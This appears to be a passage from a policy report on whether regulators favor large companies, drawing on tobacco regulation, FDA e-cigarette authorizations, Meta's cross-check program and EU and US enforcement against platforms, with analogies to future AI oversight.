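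The states soon had to defend Philip Morris, which made just over half of the annual payments. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered the company to pay more than $10 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states. Thirty-seven attorneys general asked the judge to set a bond that would not endanger the payments. California alone stood to lose $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

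The attorneys general said they were protecting state programs, not Philip Morris. Prosecutors made the same argument about innocent bystanders for HSBC, but here the bystanders were the governments themselves. The attorneys general's argument is good evidence that the payments gave states an interest in the company's survival. Governments still tried to reduce smoking despite that interest. In 2009, Congress passed a new federal tobacco law even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost state and local governments over $1 billion in taxes and settlement money within five years.

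### How small manufacturers avoided escrow

All the states in the settlement passed escrow laws, but companies outside it kept gaining market share. The arbitration panel describes several ways around the laws. A manufacturer could sell in a state for up to 15 months before its first deposit was due, then leave and start again in another state. A manufacturer that concentrated its sales in a few states could legally reclaim most of its deposits. Many manufacturers were based in countries where American states were unlikely to collect a debt.

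Some of these companies may have thought the escrow laws were unfair, but the panel's account fits Becker's theory of penalties better than Tyler's theory of legitimacy, because the companies went wherever they could avoid paying. By 2005, most states had responded with laws that let them ban the sale of any brand missing from an official list. These laws made evasion harder without making the rules fairer to small companies.

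States could also be lenient toward a smaller company. General Tobacco joined the settlement in 2004 and had 12 years to make back payments on its earlier sales. It missed part of a payment in 2006, and 42 states agreed to let it keep selling cigarettes, but they took action after it continued to miss payments.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The major tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that power. By then Philip Morris had come to favor FDA regulation, and it supported the bills that led to the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009.

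McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used the company's internal documents to study why it sought regulation. Philip Morris's bad reputation was hurting its stock price, its political influence and its employees' morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look legitimate and improve its position in lawsuits. It wanted people to see smoking as a risky choice by informed adults.

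*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) adds commercial reasons. Federal rules would replace a patchwork of state and local ones, and strict standards would keep new competitors out. Philip Morris publicly criticized two early bills while privately rallying support for them, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

Philip Morris's rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the legislation. According to Landman, they argued that limits on marketing and new products would preserve Philip Morris's lead in market share. Dissenting members quoted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) predicted "essentially a monopoly" for the largest companies because few others could afford to meet the FDA's standards.

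Barker doubts part of this argument. Less advertising would probably shrink the whole cigarette market, including Philip Morris's sales. The 1998 settlement had already restricted advertising, and constitutional free speech protections limited how much further the FDA could go. Reynolds and Lorillard were also among the four original companies in the settlement, so their complaint was about one large company's advantage over others and is weak evidence of how small manufacturers felt.

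### Rules for products already on sale

The act gave existing brands a clearer advantage. Any tobacco product on the American market on 15 February 2007 can stay on sale without the FDA's permission, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*. A newer product needs a written order from the agency. The company can get one by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one, or that it differs only by a minor change to an additive. Otherwise the company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking account of users and non-users.

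An e-cigarette launched in 2015 must pass this public health test, while a cigarette that was on sale in 2007 has never had to, even though the FDA treats the e-cigarettes it authorizes as less harmful than smoking. Congress also barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes, and it exempted menthol when it outlawed other flavors in cigarettes.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to spare existing cigarettes, since about 43 million American adults smoked. But as critics predicted, the rule protects established products from newer ones that may do less harm. It favors older brands more than larger ones, because it protects every brand that existed in 2007. An AI law that exempted models already on sale would similarly help today's leading developers, but for a much shorter time, because models become outdated much faster than cigarette brands.

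### Which e-cigarettes the FDA has authorized

In August 2016 the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes. Companies whose products were already on sale had until September 2020 to apply for permission. In practice, an applicant has to show that its product helps adult smokers quit or switch and does not attract teenagers.

The FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products by May 2026 (Pharmacy Times, 2026) and authorized three more in August (CStore Decisions, *FDA authorizes three new vape products*). The authorized products come from only five companies.

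| Company | First authorization | Ownership | Products the FDA refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor (Vuse) | October 2021 | British American Tobacco | Some products in 2021 and 2022, and menthol and mixed berry ones in 2023 |
| Logic | March 2022 | Japan Tobacco | Some products in March 2022 and two menthol ones that October |
| NJOY | April 2022 | Independent until Altria, Philip Morris USA's parent company, bought it in 2023 | Some products in 2022 |
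| Juul Labs | July 2025 | Independent, though Altria owned part of it until 2023 | Its whole range in 2022, later reversed |
| Glas | By May 2026 | Independent | None listed |

Small manufacturers can point out that three of the five now belong to large tobacco companies. But NJOY was independent when it won its first authorization, and CSP Daily News' *FDA grants marketing orders for Glas Inc. vaping products* describes Glas as independent. Fontem belongs to Imperial Brands, a large tobacco company, but it received five refusals between 2022 and 2025 and has no authorized e-cigarette. Large companies may succeed more often because they can pay for better studies, which would disadvantage small ones even if FDA reviewers were impartial.

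### The small manufacturers' case

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the FDA denied more than a million applications for candy- or fruit-flavored products under President Biden. Dozens of small American manufacturers went to court, according to Vaping360's *FDA authorizes first menthol vapes*. In the best-known case, FDA v. Wages and White Lion, two of them argued that the agency had changed its requirements after they applied. They said the agency had suggested that long-term studies were probably unnecessary, then rejected their applications for lacking strong evidence that flavored products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavored ones.

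A federal appeals court agreed with the companies, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside because it found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance. The justices left the lower court to decide whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the companies' marketing plans. They did not rule on whether the FDA favored large companies, so the ruling gave manufacturers that believed it did no reason to change their minds.

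In another ruling against the FDA, an appeals court in August 2026 overturned the agency's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavored products, finding that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

The FDA's treatment of Glas gave small manufacturers a stronger argument that the agency applies its standards inconsistently. In May 2026, the FDA authorized the company's mango and blueberry vapes, the first legal fruit flavors. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that, in a three-month study, the fruit flavors had not worked significantly better for smokers than a tobacco-flavored vape. Juul and NJOY had shown that their menthol products did. The FDA wrote in a memo that Glas's products "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit" because teenagers were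 unlikely to use them. Glas users must verify their age with a government ID, and the device works only when connected to their phone.

The lock is a real difference between Glas and the companies the FDA turned down, but the timing of the authorization encouraged suspicion. President Trump had promised while campaigning to "save" vaping and had won the support of e-cigarette companies. On the day of the authorization, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had rebuked the FDA's commissioner for approving flavored products too slowly. The FDA says other companies can now qualify with effective age controls. That will not help small businesses that sell flavored liquid in bottles, because they cannot put an electronic lock on a bottle.

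### The size and causes of the illegal market

Most e-cigarettes sold in the United States are probably illegal. *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (Burr, 2026) cites an estimate of 86%, and Altria told investors in 2025 that illicit products made up more than 60% of the market. Both have a reason to emphasize the problem, because Altria sells a legal competitor to illicit e-cigarettes and Burr, a former senator from the largest tobacco-producing state, wants the FDA to approve more e-cigarettes. The true share is hard to measure because most sales data come from convenience stores and miss many independent vape shops.

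If perceived favoritism caused much of this, the sellers would probably resent the FDA's treatment of large companies. *A Pilot Study of Retail 'Vape Shops'* found that many shop employees in the San Francisco Bay Area criticized the tobacco industry without being asked about it. However, the study did not test whether those shops broke more rules, and an employee can dislike Philip Morris without thinking that the FDA is biased.

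Demand for flavors is a simpler explanation. Until May 2026 the only legal e-cigarettes tasted of tobacco or menthol, so anyone who wanted a mango vape had to buy an illegal one. Convenience store customers may not know which products the FDA has authorized. Burr also blames the shortage of legal products, but attributes it to slow reviews rather than favoritism toward large companies.

Cheap imports probably matter too. Several companies that the FDA refused in 2024 are based in Shenzhen, China. An importer that skips the application avoids paying for the studies and is hard for American authorities to punish, as were the foreign cigarette makers that avoided escrow. Such an importer has little reason to care whether the FDA treats Reynolds and a small Texas manufacturer alike.

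Weak enforcement allows this to continue. Sellers of unauthorized products risk civil and criminal penalties, but most sales in the market are illegal, which suggests that few sellers expect to be punished. Some shops may also misunderstand the law. *The Impact of Recent Tobacco Regulations and COVID-19 Restrictions*, a 2021 survey of 60 merchants in six metropolitan areas, found that about 40% did not know or misreported whether certain state or local sales restrictions had been in effect.

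Favoritism is most plausible as a motive for American manufacturers that applied, were turned down and kept selling. Researchers could check whether these companies became more likely to sell illegal flavors after the Glas decision, compared with importers that had never applied. Even if they did, the reason might be that they thought the FDA was becoming less strict about flavors and expected lighter penalties. Most of the manufacturers known to have objected to their treatment took the FDA to court, which suggests that they still considered the legal system worth using.

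### Trust in the FDA and support for its rules

The public had more confidence in the FDA's ability to regulate tobacco than in the federal government as a whole. In a national survey from 2014 and 2015, about two thirds of both smokers and non-smokers thought the agency could regulate tobacco effectively, while 43% of adults had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in the federal government (*Understanding how perceptions of tobacco constituents and the FDA relate to effective messaging*).

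Schmidt, Kowitt and colleagues (2018), in *Attitudes towards Potential New Tobacco Control Regulations among U.S. Adults*, asked 4,337 people about four possible FDA rules. The table shows how many supported each rule and whether people who trusted the federal government were more likely to support it.

| Proposed rule | Support | Link with trust in the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Less nicotine in cigarettes | 71% | Not significant |
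| No candy or fruit flavors in e-cigarettes | 56% | More trust, more support |
| No candy or fruit flavors in small cigars | 54% | More trust, more support |
| No menthol in cigarettes | 34% | Not significant |

Each step up a five-point trust scale raised the odds of supporting the ban on e-cigarette flavors by 21%. If half of the people with no trust supported it, about 68% of those with a great deal of trust would. This counts against the theory that distrust increases demand for regulation, at least for these two rules. Trust made no clear difference to support for the most popular rule.

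Schmidt and colleagues also measured how credible people found the FDA as a tobacco regulator, but did not report a significant link between that credibility and support for any of the rules. They did not ask about favoritism toward large companies, and the survey ended before the FDA had ruled on any e-cigarette. Because the survey measured only opinions, it cannot show whether people who distrust the FDA are more likely to buy or sell illegal products.

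### A treaty that limits industry influence

Most of the world has taken the opposite approach to Congress, which let Philip Morris help shape the law. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) calls the treaty the only one of its kind that explicitly tries to manage the risks posed by a particular industry. The guidelines for Article 5.3 contain eight recommendations and discourage any contact with tobacco companies that regulation does not require.

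The results have been modest. *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019) concluded that the treaty and its guidelines had not completely prevented industry interference. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 17 Indian states with policies based on the treaty's Article 5.3 and found that implementation still fell far short.

*SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) ranked seven Southeast Asian countries by tobacco industry interference. Governments that had more unnecessary contact with the industry faced more industry influence over their policies. Brunei had the least interference, and Indonesia, which had not joined the WHO's tobacco control treaty, had the most. This would be expected if limits on contact work, but Indonesia also has a very large tobacco industry, which could explain both its absence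 from the treaty and the interference. A government that already favors tobacco companies is also likely to meet them more often.

None of these studies tested whether shutting the industry out makes smaller companies more willing to comply or the public more supportive. An AI regulator would also find the rule harder to copy, because it needs developers' help to test their models. It could still refuse to let them draft its standards, and it could publish a record of every meeting so a small developer could see who had spoken to the regulator before a rule changed.

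## Social media companies and unequal enforcement

Social media companies both enforce rules and have to obey them. Meta decides which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram, while American and European regulators decide whether to penalize Meta. Critics have accused both Meta and regulators of leniency toward the powerful. Meta's treatment of its users is an unusually detailed example of how an enforcer comes to favor some people, but governments' treatment of Meta is much more similar to AI oversight.

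### How cross-check worked

In 2013 Meta, then called Facebook, began giving some users' posts extra review before removing them. The program, now known as cross-check, is meant to prevent mistaken removals, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta told its Oversight Board, which it created to review its content decisions, that it tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make about a million mistakes a day. Wrongly removing a war reporter's post can do more harm than wrongly removing a holiday photo, so there is a reasonable case for checking some posts more carefully.

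The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) describes two routes to extra review. The older one relied on lists of protected users. In 2021, Meta added a second, which used an algorithm to select posts that Meta might have flagged by mistake, regardless of who posted them.

| | User on a list | Unlisted user whose post the algorithm selects | Other users |
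|---|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time | None |
| Post during the wait | Stays up | Stays up | Meta acts at once |
| If nobody reviews it | Stays up | Meta acts after two to four days | – |
| Share of reviewed posts that turned out to be allowed | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | 70% to 80% | – |

A listed user's post could go through five reviews, including the one that first flagged it. A regional team reviewed it next, then specialists who could make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts. The specialists could consult lawyers and public policy staff or pass the decision to senior executives. If reviewers at any stage found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

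The extra reviews favored listed users even if every reviewer was impartial. Suppose each extra review has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a post that breaks the rules. If reviewers make mistakes independently, the post has a 19% chance of staying up after two extra reviews and a 34% chance after four.

In October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. They included politicians, journalists, political dissidents, and valuable advertisers, whom Meta protected partly for revenue. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add someone to a list. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. The Board concluded that a key purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could complain directly to Meta's leadership or start a public controversy.

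### The 2021 leak and the Board's findings

The Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of Facebook's cross-check program in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* recounts the Journal's finding that Facebook had exempted prominent users from "some or all" of its rules. Tech Policy Press puts the number of protected users in the millions, far above Meta's figure for October 2021, though the two figures may refer to different dates or definitions.

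In one case, the Brazilian soccer player Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of another person without their consent. It stayed online for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews. Some protected users also had 24 hours to edit or delete a rule-breaking post to avoid a penalty. Internal documents described the exemptions as "not publicly defensible".

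After the leak, Meta asked the Board for advice and fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions. In December 2022, the Board concluded that the program seemed designed more for Meta's business interests than for human rights. Journalists and civil society groups lacked the clear path onto the lists that business partners and government leaders had. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average and about 12 days in the United States, and one took 222 days. People see most posts soon after they go up, so removing one a week later prevents little harm.

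The numbers partly support Meta's explanation. In some periods as many as 90% of the listed users' flagged posts turned out to be allowed, and Meta would have removed them without the extra review. In other periods the figure was only 30%, so most of the posts cross-check kept online broke the rules. Meta also gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether these decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. Reviewers who hesitate to annoy celebrities would find more posts to be allowed without judging them any more accurately.

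Unlisted users had a different reason to complain, which was that Meta employed too few reviewers to check all the posts its algorithm selected for a second look. Most of their posts that did get one were also allowed, so Meta probably removed many harmless posts just because nobody had time to read them. Removing celebrities' posts faster would have made the system more equal without helping these users. A small AI developer might likewise gain more from a proper hearing than from harsher treatment of Google.

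### Meta's promises and retreats

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 fully and 15 partly, said it would consider one and rejected five. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that hostile users would target them. That may be true, but without the marks the public can't see whom Meta protects.

Meta agreed to separate people protected for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons where possible, and to audit most of its lists every year. In late 2024, however, it began to expand cross-check and moved its regional specialists to the final stage of review. Meta then weakened four of its commitments:

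- It went from partly separating the business and human rights lists to assessing whether it could do so.
- It made the same change to its promise to have independent specialists choose whom to protect.
- It no longer guaranteed that people able to consider context would review every post important to human rights.
- It went from promising regular searches for errors that accidentally block enforcement to assessing whether they were feasible.

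As of its report for the second half of 2025, Meta had partly restored the promise about specialists but was still assessing whether to separate the lists. It had not yet published the promised statistics on delays and errors.

According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. This expansion does not necessarily favor the powerful. Since late 2024, Meta has also given ordinary users something like the second chance that celebrities once had. People who break a less serious rule for the first time can complete a short lesson to have the warning removed from their record. More than 7 million Facebook users qualified in one three-month period. An enforcer can reduce favoritism by being more lenient to everyone, although a safety regulator could rarely do that without increasing the danger.

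Complaints about inconsistency continue. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for mistakenly removing an account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections. It asked why cross-check had not covered the movement's accounts. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board also had "due process concerns" about account bans.

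### Fair treatment and repeat violations

Tyler, whose theory links fair procedures to obedience, has also studied social media with Katsaros, Meares and colleagues. *Social media governance* (2021) surveyed Facebook users who had broken a rule and tracked whether they did so again. Those who thought the platform's process was fairer were less likely to break the rules again. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (2022), by several of the same researchers, found a similar link among penalized Twitter users.

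These studies improve on many surveys by comparing people's opinions with what they later did. But like the policing surveys, they do not prove that fair treatment improves behavior.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico) reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider a reply that its software judged offensive. These users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who did not see the prompt. The experiment shows that a platform can change behavior slightly without penalizing users, but it does not show whether perceived fairness matters, because the prompt could work even on someone who considers Twitter very unfair.

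Ignorance of the rules is another explanation for violations. Nearly 50% of respondents to a Meta survey said they "didn't know the rule" they had broken, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. Some may have been making excuses, but those who really didn't know the rule can't have broken it to protest favoritism.

None of this research measured how users react when a platform favors someone else. A person could think Facebook handled their own case fairly and still be furious about how it handled Neymar's. R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* called the program a further blow to public trust in Facebook, but that was a think tank's opinion. Meta could test the leak's effect on users' behavior by comparing violations before and after September 2021 in countries where the leak got heavy press coverage and countries where it got little. It would need a count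 of violations that didn't depend on its own enforcement, which also changed after the leak.

### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking a privacy order from a 2012 settlement, which had not included a fine. The new penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the largest share of turnover that the EU can fine a big developer under the AI Act. Facebook also had to create a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify regularly that the company was complying.

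Two of the five commissioners still voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it protected executives from liability and left the company's financial incentives unchanged. A company can therefore seem favored even when it pays a record fine, especially if the public hoped its leaders would be punished.

In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the new order too, which the company denied. If the accusation was right, the simplest explanation is Becker's, that the expected penalty was too small to change a profitable business. Facebook had received the supposed favor, so its conduct is weak evidence of how others react to favoritism.

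Twitter's record doesn't help much either. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. It did this from 2013 to 2019, so nearly all of the misconduct came before Facebook's settlement.

The settlement did not quickly lead to a stricter national law. Five years later, Congress still had not passed a general privacy law, despite several attempts. California had passed one in 2018, a year before the settlement.

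### Ireland and European data protection

Europe offers better evidence that apparent leniency can lead to stricter enforcement. Under the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, a company's main regulator is usually the one in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Critics argued that Ireland was slow to act against companies that brought it jobs and tax revenue. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed this portrayal of its work.

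Slow decisions by Ireland's data protection regulator do not prove favoritism, because it had to investigate many of the world's largest technology companies and consult other countries' regulators before reaching a decision. But those regulators also thought some of its proposed penalties were too low. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million. After the other regulators objected, it fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021. In 2023 they required it to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and it imposed a record €1.2 billion fine.

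The EU also changed its laws. In 2025 it adopted deadlines for data protection cases that involve several countries. The Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, made the European Commission the main enforcer against the largest platforms. Frustration with Ireland was one argument for this, but supporters also wanted a single regulator with enough expertise. The AI Act similarly puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, so a large developer can't choose its regulator by choosing where in Europe to put its headquarters.

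This fits the theory that distrust increases demand for regulation, but officials and campaigners drove much of the change. It also shows that people who distrust one regulator may transfer its powers to another rather than abandon the rules. There is less evidence about compliance. Meta kept sending data to the United States during years of legal disputes, but it had a strong commercial reason to do so whatever it thought of Ireland's fairness.

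### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

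On the same day, the Commission accepted TikTok's promises to improve its own advertising archive and did not fine the company. Someone who saw only the two outcomes could suspect bias against an American company or against Musk. The Commission could answer that TikTok had offered to fix the problem. Regulators often reward cooperation, but this can look like favoritism unless they publish what each company offered and check that the companies keep their promises.

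American officials called the fine an attack on American companies. Later that month, the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the act, and on four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. American officials had already criticized the act for months before the fine, and that pressure did not prevent it. The pressure could still make the Commission more cautious in later cases. A European company without such a powerful ally might then conclude that it faces stricter enforcement than X. X, meanwhile, could cite the fine as evidence that the Commission had singled it out.

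### Which relationship resembles AI oversight

Governments' treatment of platforms is a better guide to AI oversight than platforms' treatment of their users. In both platform and AI regulation, a few regulators face a small number of rich companies, which can negotiate, go to court and ask their own government for help. Google and Meta are subject to both. The companies' lawyers follow rivals' cases closely, whereas a Facebook user may never hear of cross-check. The platforms' history suggests that apparent leniency can lead to stronger enforcement powers, but it does not show whether rivals complied less because a regulator had favored another company.

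Meta's relationship with its users is more like an AI company's relationship with the people who use its chatbot. The company writes the terms of use, and its software detects most violations. The cross-check case would be directly relevant if an AI developer suspended ordinary users for requests it allowed from a large customer.

Cross-check also shows how favoritism can result from a reasonable concern about mistakes. An AI regulator might give a large developer extra reviews before ordering it to withdraw a model, because a wrong decision would disrupt millions of users. If the reviews had no deadline, the model would stay available for as long as they lasted, while a small developer's model might come off the market the same day.
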